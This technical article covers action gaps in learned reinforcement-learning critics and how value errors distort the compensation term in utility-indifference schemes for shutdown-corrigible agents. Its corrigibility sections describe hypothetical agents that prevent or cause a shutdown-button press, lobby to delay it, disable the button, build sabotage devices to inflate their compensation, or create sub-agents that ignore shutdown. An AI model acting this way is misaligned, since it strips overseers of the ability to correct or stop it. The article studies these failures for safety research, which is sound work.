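# Small value differences in approximate critics: action gaps, gap-increasing operators and shutdown compensation

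## Values, action gaps and the compensation term

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent is in some state (everything about its situation that affects what happens next), takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so an action that earns little reward now may still be the right one if it leads to more later. Most methods therefore learn values, which are estimates of how much reward lies ahead. A known weakness of learned values is that each can be nearly right while the small difference between two of them is badly wrong. Such differences decide which action an agent takes, and they also set the size of the reward given as compensation in utility indifference, a family of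 proposals for agents that do not resist shutdown.

### Rewards, values and critics

Later rewards usually count for less. A reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. If a machine earns 10 at every step forever, its rewards are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

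A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Two functions measure how good a policy is, and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives both in their standard form. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s for an agent that follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a in state s and only then follows the policy. With r for the reward of the coming step and s′ for the state it leads to,

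Q(s,a) = the expected value of r + γV(s′).

Suppose the machine that earns 10 a step reaches a state where it can either continue or comply with a request to shut down. Continuing is worth 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. If it complies, the machine loses a fifth of one step's work and then runs as before, so complying is worth 8 + 0.9 × 100 = 98. The greedy choice is the action with the highest Q, which here is to continue, so V(s) is also 100.

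Outside toy problems, the agent has to learn these numbers. A critic is a learned function that estimates V or Q. The learning rule usually adds the reward that has just arrived to the discounted value that the critic currently gives the next state, then moves the old estimate towards that total, without waiting for all the later rewards. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the critic values the next state at 103 when the true value is 100, the target for complying is 100.7 instead of 98.

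The Bellman operator is the exact form of the update. It averages over all possible rewards and next states, and assumes the best next action. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table of Q-values by at most γ, so repeated application leads to the optimal values from any starting point. But that guarantee requires a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A robot or a video game has far too many states for one, so the critic must use function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula, usually a neural network, that has fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. States and actions then share parameters and therefore errors, which is how small differences in value get lost.

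### The action gap and the advantage

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define the action gap as the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. For the machine it is 100 − 98 = 2. The advantage of an action measures the same thing from the other side:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Continuing has an advantage of 0 and complying has an advantage of −2. Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage.

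The two action values, 100 and 98, differ by only 2. Each includes 90 for the discounted future after the next step, which is the same whichever action the machine takes. The gap comes from the remaining 10 and 8.

The exact size of the gap hardly matters for choosing an action. If a critic valued continuing at 310 and complying at 309, its totals would be wrong by a factor of three and its gap by half, but the greedy choice would still be correct. Methods that take the gap itself as an input are more sensitive to this error. Compensation meant to equal exactly what the machine loses by complying would be set at 1 instead of 2 if it were calculated from those estimates.

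### Utility indifference

An agent whose future is worth 100 if it keeps running and 98 if it shuts down has a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button. One proposal is to compensate the agent for the value it would lose by shutting down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives first. Armstrong proposed altering the AI's utility function so that the explosion makes no difference to it. Seizing the explosives would then only complicate its plans.

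The construction needs a chance event, one outcome of which will almost certainly set off the explosives. Armstrong groups all possible worlds by their history up to that event. Within each group, he leaves utility unchanged in the worlds without an explosion. In the worlds with one, he subtracts their average utility and adds the average utility of the worlds without one. Both sets of worlds then have the same expected utility, and he proves that the agent's decisions up to the event do not depend on the probability of the explosion. The method requires access to the original utility function but not an understanding of it.

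Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, rebuilt the idea around a button. Their agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes its normal work and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to add a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. *Corrigibility* shows that the agent will then give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high.

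Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated this balance in a toy model of a car factory. The agent running the factory builds ten cars per step. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and then 1 for each electric car. It can also build nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later press. If the reward for an electric car is 2, it doesn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

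A fixed sum that balances today will not balance for long, either. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery: its normal future is suddenly worth far more, and so is preventing shutdown. Their answer is to replace the fixed sum with one that depends on the action a that the agent has already taken:

f(a) = E[U_N given no press, after a] − E[U_S given a press, after a].

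Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend this to agents that act over many steps and switch from one reward function to another at a known time. Just after the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the best value it could still have earned under the old reward minus the value it will earn under the new one. They prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the switch and for the new reward afterwards. Their example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to whoever wears one. Without the corrective reward, it gives everybody a wristband, because that earns an expected 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.5 for judging ages honestly. The corrective reward cancels the later drinks income, so the robot no longer has a reason to misjudge ages.

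In the most general definition, both parts of the corrective reward are the agent's own estimates. The proof replaces these estimates with true values and assumes that the agent knows the true model of its world, but a learned critic provides neither the true values nor the true model.

### Paying the difference

One identity lies under all these versions. At the moment of a press, let V_N be the value of continuing under the normal reward and V_S the value of behaving as required after the press. The compensation term is

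C = V_N − V_S.

If nobody presses the button, the agent's future is worth V_N. If somebody does, the agent receives compensation C = V_N − V_S, so its future is worth V_S + C = V_N. For the machine, V_S is 98 and C is 2, so the value is 100 either way and the agent gains nothing by steering towards either outcome.

The shutdown reward produces the shutdown, because it takes over when the button is pressed and the required behaviour scores best under it. Soares and colleagues show that the payment does not affect the agent's choice at that point, since the agent receives the same payment whatever it does next. C is not always an action gap. In the machine's case, one reward function scores both actions, so C, the action gap and the size of the advantage of complying are all 2. Where shutdown has its own reward function, V_N and V_S come from separate value functions, and C is the difference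 between their values at one state.

Holtman's correction function shows the two parts most plainly. The agent earns the normal reward R_N until the press and the shutdown reward R_S from the press onwards, and in the step of the press itself it also receives

f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where each V is the value, from that very state, of an agent that pursues the reward in brackets. Adding V(R_N) restores the normal utility that the press has taken away. Subtracting V(R_S) removes the utility of life after the press from the agent's earlier calculations, so that it has no cause to hurry there. Holtman proves, under stated conditions on the agent and its world, that the value at the press equals the normal value. In the factory simulation the lobbying disappears at every level of lobbying power he shows.

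The agent's incentives depend on whether both values are computed at the press, as in Holtman's compensation term, or one step earlier, as Soares and colleagues do. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Under their formula, the agent gains by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of "what the agent would have got without a press" becomes 10, and the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10. Holtman's term is computed after the coin has landed, which leaves the agent indifferent to the arm, though not opposed to it.

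Subtracting V(R_S) also creates a hazard, because anything that lowers it raises the compensation. Holtman found that his agent would build a device to sabotage electric car production whenever the device detected an agent running on R_S alone. Such an agent exists only in the compensation calculation, so the device raises the compensation without ever disrupting real production. He removed the problem by changing how the agent computes the two values. Other problems remain even when C is exact. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction, and so may build other agents that ignore one.

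### The payment and the incentive to interfere

C is easy to confuse with another difference, the one between interfering with the button and leaving it alone. Say that a press has probability p if the agent leaves the button alone and probability q if it interferes, that interfering costs k in lost reward, and that the press follows at once, so that discounting plays no part. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth V_N − pC and interfering is worth V_N − qC − k. Interfering therefore comes out ahead by

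(p − q)C − k.

Suppose the machine faces an even chance of a press, and disabling the button reduces its expected value by 0.4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 99 and disabling it 99.6, so the machine disables it. With the correct compensation, leaving it alone is worth 100 and disabling it is still worth 99.6, so the machine leaves it alone. This margin of 0.4 doesn't depend on either probability or on C. If the shutdown were permanent and C were 100, disabling the button would be worth 49.6 more than leaving it alone if there were no compensation, but still 0.4 less with the correct compensation.

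Correct compensation leaves an agent with no reason to avoid interfering with its shutdown button except what it would lose by doing so, which is not much protection when the loss is small. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a model by Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave the button alone, prevent the press or press it itself, all without giving anything up. Even a slight preference for the future without a press then leads it to prevent the press. Compensation removes that preference but doesn't add one for leaving the button alone. In Holtman's simulations, an agent with correct compensation neither presses nor disables the button if doing so cuts that step's car production by 1%. If production is unaffected, the agent is indifferent, and if production rises by 1%, it does one or the other. Holtman recommends building the button so that tampering uses up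 substantial resources. Hudson replaces the compensation with a reward computed as though the agent had refused the update, and gives much the same warning about that scheme.

How accurate the compensation must be also depends on the cost k of manipulation. Soares and colleagues note that a roughly correct value may be enough when k is large, and that it must be closer to the true value as k gets smaller.

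### When the compensation term is small

Whether C is a small difference between large numbers depends on what the shutdown involves. Subtracting V_S from V_N cancels any reward the two branches share, so C is small compared with either value when the branches share most of their reward.

A short pause is the clearest case. If the machine stops completely for one step and then resumes, V_S = γV_N and C = (1 − γ)V_N. With a steady reward of 10 a step, C is 10 whatever the discount factor, but V_N is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. C therefore becomes a smaller fraction of V_N as the agent's horizon grows.

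When the switch to another task is permanent, by contrast, the ratio of C to V_N depends on how similar the two tasks' rewards are. If the old task gives a reward of 10 per step and the new one 9.8, C is 2% of V_N at any discount factor, because the loss continues for as long as the reward does. In Holtman's factory example, the reward is 20 per step before the button press and 10 after it, so C is half of V_N.

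C can also look small when both branches receive the same large stream of reward, such as income from work already finished. At γ = 0.9, an extra 100 per step on each branch adds 1,000 to both V_N and V_S but leaves C unchanged. The correct compensation is therefore the same, but it is a much smaller part of what the critic has to estimate.

In the extreme case, shutdown is permanent and the agent receives no reward afterwards. V_S is then close to zero and C is close to V_N, so estimating C is about as hard as estimating an ordinary value.

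| Case | γ | V_N | V_S | C | C as a share of V_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief stop, a fifth of one step lost | 0.9 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| Full pause of one step | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Full pause of one step | 0.999 | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Permanent switch to a task paying 9.8 a step | 0.9 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| Holtman's factory, if it ran for ever | 0.9 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
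| Permanent shutdown | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Armstrong's explosives belong in the bottom row. Critics that blur small differences would be a minor problem for utility indifference if people wanted only that kind of shutdown. But Holtman argues that an agent that accepts corrections to its goals while it keeps running would be far more useful than one that can only stop. Modest corrections of that kind fall in the upper rows, where the compensation term is a percent or two of the values it is calculated from.

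## How approximate critics lose small differences

A critic can lose the gap between two actions for two reasons. The true gap may be so small relative to the action values that even a slight error in them is larger than the gap. Or the gap may be large enough to matter, but the critic is too coarse to reproduce it because its states share parameters and its training puts little weight on gaps. A bigger network may fix the second problem, but it doesn't change the true gap.

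### Short time steps

A robot that picks a new action every hundredth of a second can correct a bad choice almost at once, so each choice matters little. Leemon Baird, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued informally in the 1990s that the values of different actions must therefore get closer together as decisions get faster. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved this in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*.

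In their setting the world runs continuously. The agent chooses an action every δt seconds and holds it until the next choice. F(s,a) is the speed and direction in which action a moves the state. Reward arrives at a rate of r(s,a) per second, so one step earns r(s,a)δt. With γ now standing for the discount over a full second, each step has a discount of γ^δt, which keeps the agent's horizon the same in seconds however short its steps are. The action value is then

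Q(s,a) = r(s,a)δt + γ^δt V(s′).

A short step moves the state only a short way, to s′ ≈ s + F(s,a)δt. If V is smooth, it changes over that distance by about its slope, ∇V(s), times the distance:

V(s′) ≈ V(s) + ∇V(s)·F(s,a)δt.

The discount is also close to 1, since γ^δt ≈ 1 + δt ln γ. In each of these approximations the error shrinks faster than δt does. Putting them into the first equation, and dropping the terms that contain δt more than once, gives

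Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δt × (r(s,a) + ∇V(s)·F(s,a) + V(s) ln γ).

So Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt), where O(δt) stands for an amount that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. The terms V(s) and V(s) ln γ are the same for every action, so two actions a and b differ by only about

δt × (r(s,a) − r(s,b) + ∇V(s)·(F(s,a) − F(s,b))).

Halving the time step halves the difference between the values of actions in a state and hardly changes V. As the time step approaches zero, those values become equal, so in the limit Q contains no information about which action is best.

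In a state worth 100, the better of two actions might be worth 1 more than the other when the agent acts once a second. A critic whose estimates are off by 0.1% of V would be excellent by ordinary standards.

| Actions per second | V | True gap | Error of 0.1% of V | Error as a multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | about 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

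The critic ranks the two actions reliably at one action per second, but at a hundred the ranking depends almost entirely on its errors, unless those errors are nearly the same for both actions and cancel.

The proof assumes that V is smooth, which isn't always true. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that has to swing upright. From some positions it can go straight up, and from others it must first swing back and forth to gather speed. V jumps at the boundary between these two sets of positions, so an action that carries the pendulum across it changes V by a fixed amount, however brief the action is. Permanent shutdown causes the same kind of jump. It lowers the value by the same amount however short the time step is, while the loss from a one-step pause shrinks with the step.

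Tallec and colleagues found that, with a standard method for continuous control, shorter time steps lowered the scores of two simulated walking robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, and made results on the pendulum more erratic. On a cart-and-pole task, noise hid any trend. Vanishing gaps are probably only part of the reason, because shorter time steps also require different learning rates and a different way of exploring. Their method, Deep Advantage Updating, changes all three together.

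The theorem is about continuous time, but the same thing happens wherever many small actions add up to one result, as when a language model writes out the solution to a maths problem. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each step of such a solution changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one solution shown in the paper, a single step was decisive, and the model always got the answer right from then on.

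### Training by squared error

Small true gaps would be harmless if critics made the same error on every action. They usually don't, and one reason is the quantity that training minimises, which for most critics is the squared difference between estimates and targets. For two actions, the sum of squared errors splits exactly into two parts:

(error in first value)² + (error in second value)² = 2 × (error in their average)² + ½ × (error in their gap)².

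In the earlier example, continuing is worth 100 to the machine and complying with a shutdown request is worth 98. A critic that values both at 99 gets the average right but loses the gap, and its squared errors add up to 2. A critic that values them at 110 and 108 gets the gap exactly right, but its squared errors add up to 200. The first critic's total squared error is a hundred times smaller, even though it gives no basis for choosing between the actions and the second critic ranks them correctly.

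The gap matters even less across many states. If true values vary between states with a standard deviation of 30, their variance is 900. Erasing every gap of 2 adds an average squared error of 1, so the critic still accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Squared error is lowest only when every value is exactly right, so a network with enough capacity, data and training time would eventually learn the gaps too. When any of these is limited, learning the gaps reduces the error least.

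Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, give an example of two states whose true values are 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but rank the states correctly, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but rank them incorrectly.

Weaver and Baxter then built a case in which training starts with the best policy and moves away from it. An agent moves between states A and B, and receives a reward of 1 each time it goes from B to B. One action leads to A with probability 0.8 and the other leads to B with probability 0.8, so the best policy always takes the second. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. The critic has a single parameter, w, and values A at 2w and B at w. It can rank B above A only if w is negative, but both true values are positive. They started training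 at w = −10, where the greedy policy is optimal even though the value estimates are far off. Training moved w to 0.88, the value with the smallest squared error, which puts A at 1.76 and B at 0.88, so the greedy policy then takes the wrong action in both states.

This critic is very small, so the researchers looked for the same effect in backgammon. They trained simple neural networks by self-play and tested them against a fixed program. In about half of the runs, play improved, then got clearly worse before it recovered. To find out what happened to the value error during such a decline, they froze one network as the player and trained a copy on the frozen network's games. The copy's share of wins fell from 46% to 30%. To measure its error, they estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The error rose at first, then fell by half while the copy's play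 kept getting worse.

Baxter and Bartlett (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (written about 2000, with a 2025 online copy) that a greedy policy depends only on how the critic ranks the states the agent could reach next. They add that a network may be able to represent a good ranking even if it can't represent the true values with any accuracy, but that minimising value error is not the way to find that ranking.

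### Shared parameters

Because a network's estimates share parameters, correcting the one for a given state and action also moves others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the size of this side effect when the update is small. If an update corrects Q(s,a), the estimate for some other state and action moves by about

step size × K × TD error.

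The temporal-difference (TD) error is the learning target for (s,a) minus the current estimate. K is the dot product of the two estimates' gradients and measures how much the estimates depend on the same parameters.

In a state outside the update, each action has its own K. The gap between two actions stays the same if their Ks are equal, because both estimates move by the same amount. Otherwise the gap changes, even though the agent has learned nothing new about that state. For example, an update for some distant state might raise the machine's estimate for continuing by 2 and its estimate for complying by 5, taking them from 100 and 98 to 102 and 103. The machine would now comply, although both estimates would still be within about 5% of the true values.

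The estimate being corrected also doesn't move by the amount the update rule calls for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares two definitions of the TD error that textbooks treat as one. The first is the target minus the current estimate, and the second is the change in the estimate after an update, divided by the step size. In a table the two are equal. In a linear critic updated on one example at a time, the second quantity equals the first multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector for that state and action, so they agree only if that length is 1. Updating on a batch mixes in the errors of the other examples, and in nonlinear networks this simple relation no longer holds.

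Rojas and Lee measured the divergence in two tasks, with four runs of each. In balancing a pendulum, it was larger for a network with two hidden layers and batch updates than for a linear critic without them. In the Atari game Breakout, it was larger for a network of 6.7 million parameters than for one of 0.4 million. The divergence shrank as learning settled down. They did not measure action gaps, but their result suggests that a correction of 0.1 meant to restore a small gap may change the estimate by 0.05 or 0.3 instead. The correction also changes every other estimate that shares the parameters.

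### Noise and the maximum

Critics also learn from noisy targets. If the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, one attempt gives little information about the chance of success, and a smaller gap does not reduce the noise. Distinguishing a 51% chance from a 50% chance with a standard error of half the gap takes about 20,000 attempts from each starting point, while a gap of ten percentage points takes about 200. Shorter time steps make this worse. Under the scaling Tallec and colleagues give for environments with random disturbances, going from one action per second to a hundred cuts the gap a hundredfold but the noise in each update only tenfold.

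The Bellman update assumes the best next action, so each target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, which is more likely than the others to be too high. Averaging over many updates therefore doesn't remove such noise, as it would if updates used every estimate equally. The resulting overestimate is called maximisation bias. If two actions are both worth 100, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger estimate averages 100.56. With 18 equally good actions, the number in the full Atari set, the largest averages 101.8.

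The bias is greatest when actions are nearly equal. If the two actions were worth 100 and 98, with the same noise, the larger estimate would exceed 100 by only 0.05 on average, because the worse action would seldom have the higher estimate.

Bootstrapping then carries the bias back to earlier states. If every state has two equally good actions, the noise is fresh each time and the discount is 0.9, the maximum in every target is too high by 0.56, and the value of each action ends up too high by 0.9 × 0.56 / (1 − 0.9), or about 5. The gaps would not change if all actions had the same excess, but an action that leads to states with many near-ties or very noisy estimates has a larger excess than one that leads to clear choices, so part of its estimated lead over the alternatives comes from noise.

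The standard remedy for the upward bias, used by the Atari agent DoubleDQN, is to choose the next action with one set of parameters and estimate its value with another, so that the error that causes an action to be chosen does not also set the target. This reduces the bias, but the estimates still change whenever the network learns about something else.

### Policy churn

The share of states in which an update changes the greedy action gives some indication of how stable a critic's action gaps are. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this share in agents learning Atari games by comparing each network with a copy one update older, on states drawn from the agent's stored experience. In a typical run of DQN (deep Q-network), one update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Across 15 games, with three runs of each, the average was about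 9% for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Much of this change is unrelated to improvement. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed at each update after the agent had stopped improving.

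Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of the churn one at a time. Adding redundant actions made little difference. Churn also stayed high when they trained on a fixed distribution of data, and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the returns that actually followed. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear critic on top, though it also fell substantially under advantage learning, which widens the estimated gaps. They explain churn by combining two of the causes above, noisy updates and a network in which any update can change every value.

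Churn did less harm than one might expect from these numbers. Many of the reversals were between actions that made no difference to the score, and the switching helped the agents explore. On many games they learned well without deliberately random actions, but performance often collapsed when the experimenters removed the churn as well. An agent loses little by switching between two nearly equal actions, but a payment calculated from the same estimates would shift with each update.

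Tang and Berseth later tried to reduce the churn by adding a training penalty for changes in the estimates on a second batch of data, which the current update isn't supposed to affect. In small versions of Atari games, the penalty made both the values and the greedy actions of DoubleDQN much steadier, and its scores went up. They applied the same idea to policies, where it helped most with large networks. With a network four times wider than usual, a simulated four-legged robot scored 4,917 with the penalty and 3,014 without it. *SingularClip* (2026) describes a 2025 continuation by Tang and colleagues, which reduces churn so that agents can keep learning as their tasks change. None of these methods guarantees correct gaps, because a critic's estimates can be steady and still wrong.

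### Ranking the next step in language models

Churn shows that gaps are unstable, but not how often the critic ranks actions in the wrong order at any one time. This is easier to test with language models, because an experimenter can return to any point in a text, let the model continue from there many times and count the successes.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the critic in PPO (proximal policy optimization) could pick the best next step in a solution. PPO uses the critic's values to decide which parts of a model's output to encourage. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters and worked on competition mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing, which is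 right one time in five. Yet it scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns, and by the end of training 65% of its values were within 0.05 of the true value.

The critic missed differences between steps that were detectable in the same test. Averaging a handful of fresh continuations from each step, nine by default, picked out the best step with high accuracy. Noise in the test alone therefore doesn't explain the critic's errors, although the "true" value, estimated from 256 continuations, can have a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the gap between many steps.

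More accurate value estimates can help a critic choose between options. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared an ordinary critic, which outputs a number directly, with a generative one, which writes its assessment as text. On problems like those in training, the generative critic's value error was a fifth lower. The difference was much greater when the critics had to pick the best of several candidate continuations. As the number of candidates grew, the ordinary critic's accuracy fell quickly towards chance, while the generative critic's stayed much higher.

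A critic can do well on some tests by telling good situations from bad ones, even if it is poor at telling good actions from bad ones. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Sudoku, where the critic scores each cell of a proposed solution. Across 96 solutions, low scores identified the wrong cells well, mostly because the critic gave every cell a lower score in solutions that contained mistakes. Within those solutions, a right cell scored higher than a wrong one in only 56–63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

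Robot critics have the same weakness. In *Mulligan* (2026), a critic scored candidate actions for a robot that learned to insert a marker. Extending the critic's training from 150,000 to 475,000 updates raised the average value it gave to the start of successful attempts from 0.004 to 0.082, but made the highest candidate score a worse predictor of success. The AUROC of that score, which is the chance that a successful attempt outscores a failed one, fell from 0.596 to 0.514, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *Mulligan* notes that even a high AUROC would not have proved that the critic could choose between actions, because easy states raise the scores of all their candidates.

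Critics also have trouble tracking changes in the chance of success within a single solution. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successive points in the same solution to see whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the chance of success. In one case, the model wrongly declared that an equation had only one solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Over many such comparisons, a PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

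They then kept the policy fixed and trained three critics on the same task. A critic trained with squared error was right 50.5% of the time. Cross-entropy, which also scores each value separately, gave 50.7%, so replacing squared error is not enough by itself. A critic that builds each value by adding changes to a running total reached 52.7%. This was only 2.2 points better than squared error, but training with that critic raised average maths scores by 7.0 points on one model and 8.4 on another.

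*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how such weak rankings can be useful. Its agent carries out household tasks in a text game, and a critic estimates the chance of success. The critic correctly ordered 57% of 195 pairs of actions that were taken from the same state and appeared to differ in their chance of success. The median difference between its two estimates was 0.008. Its accuracy rose with the estimated difference, from 53% in the half of the pairs with the smallest differences to 71% in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly.

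Three continuations per action give only a rough measure of its chance of success. If the true chances are 60% and 50%, and the trials come out unequal, they favour the better action only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong on more than a third of such pairs. The figure of 57% therefore probably understates the critic's ability. The agent's success rate was 70.4% when it took the action whose next state the critic valued most, compared with 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the candidates. Most close calls matter little, and the critic was usually right about the few choices that decide a task. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) likewise shows in theory that a critic's credit signal keeps two actions in the right order, on average, whenever their true chances of success differ by more than a margin set by the critic's error.

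The evidence for training critics directly on differences is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared critics that learn the effect of each step in a chain of reasoning with critics that learn the value at each point, from which differences are then calculated. When the aim was to predict how steps changed the chance of a correct answer, only the critics trained on values learned anything useful. Adding a penalty for pairs in the wrong order brought no measurable gain in any of 16 comparisons.

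All of these tests score order or direction, so a critic can pass them with differences of the wrong size. There is some evidence that the right size takes longer to learn. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic that scored whole attempts matched the average return within about 20 training steps. By step 200 it could rank attempts by how likely they were to succeed, but its values still could not be read as probabilities.

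## When a blurred gap changes the agent's choice

Agents often act well on poor value estimates. In the mountain-car problem, a standard test, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Agents learn to reach the top in the fewest possible steps while their value estimates are still far from the truth. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) attributes this to action gaps. A critic's errors change the agent's choice only where the gap is small, and a wrong choice there loses little value.

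### The 2ε rule

Suppose all of a critic's estimates are within ε of the true action values. At worst, the estimate for the best action is too low by ε and the estimate for a rival is too high by ε, so the errors can close a gap of up to 2ε but no more. Where the gap is larger than that, the greedy choice is correct. Where it is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most 2ε however many actions there are, because

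true value of the chosen action ≥ its estimate − ε ≥ estimate for the best action − ε ≥ true value of the best action − 2ε.

The machine from the earlier example gets 100 by continuing and 98 by complying with a shutdown request. Any critic accurate to within 0.9 makes the right choice there, and more accuracy would not improve the choice. A critic accurate only to within 5 may choose wrongly, but the machine then loses only 2, well below the 10 that such a critic could lose in the worst case. The household-task critic of Gao and colleagues fits this pattern, since it was far more reliable when one option was clearly better than when the options were close.

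An agent can make such mistakes at every step. Its loss from any state is what it gives up by the current choice plus the discounted loss from the next state, so the total is a discounted sum of single mistakes along the path the agent actually takes. If each mistake costs at most 2ε, the total is at most

2ε / (1 − γ).

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an older bound of this kind and extended it to Q-learning, the family of methods to which DQN belongs. Such bounds limit how much a greedy agent can lose from small value errors, but they are pessimistic. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula allows a loss of 20, a fifth of what the machine can earn. To lose that much, an agent would have to meet a gap of 2 and choose wrongly at every step.

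### How rare small gaps are

Farahmand improved the bound by adding an assumption about how many states have small gaps. There must be constants c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 such that

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c t^ζ for every t > 0.

The left side is the share of states whose gap is positive but no larger than t, with each state weighted by how often an optimal agent visits it in the long run. The exponent ζ sets how quickly that share must shrink as t approaches zero. Halving t halves the permitted share if ζ = 1 and quarters it if ζ = 2. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition holds for every problem.

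The proof, which Farahmand gives for two actions, changes one step of the classical argument. The mistake in a state costs nothing unless the gap lies between 0 and 2ε, and it never costs more than 2ε. Its average over states is therefore at most

2ε × P(0 < gap ≤ 2ε) ≤ 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

A more accurate critic thus gains twice, since its mistakes are both smaller and rarer.

Adding up the mistakes over time requires a correction, because a flawed agent doesn't visit the same states as an optimal one. For each number of steps ahead, Farahmand takes the largest factor by which the agent could visit some region more often than the optimal agent does. M is the discounted sum of these factors, for whichever policy makes it largest. The result is

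loss ≤ M c (2ε)^(1+ζ).

If the two agents visit states equally often, M is 1/(1 − γ), as in the classical bound. If some policy can reach states that the optimal agent never visits, M may be infinite, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

For an example with ζ = 1, suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so that c = 0.1, and that γ = 0.9 and M = 10.

| Critic's largest error ε | Share of states where the choice can be wrong | Classical bound on loss | Action-gap bound on loss |
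|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.0004 |

Each tenfold cut in the error lowers the classical bound tenfold and the action-gap bound a hundredfold.

The constant c matters as well as the exponent ζ. If an agent acts a hundred times as often and every gap shrinks a hundredfold, ζ stays at 1 but c rises from 0.1 to 10. The critic must then be a hundred times more accurate to keep the same share of states safe.

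Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) argue in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an exponent of 1 is a reasonable default for continuous states. The best action usually changes at a boundary in the state space. The gap is zero on that boundary and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so the share of states with a gap below t is roughly proportional to t. Hu and colleagues prove this for action values that are linear in the state's features and give an informal argument for other cases. With finitely many states, there is a smallest positive gap, and the loss is zero once 2ε falls below it.

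### Loss falls faster than value error

Farahmand tested the idea on a random walk along a chain of 500 states, with a discount factor of 0.95, using value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to a full table. After k rounds, the largest value error was proportional to 0.95^k, while the greedy policy's loss was roughly proportional to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, a hundred rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 170 and the loss by a factor of about 13,000.

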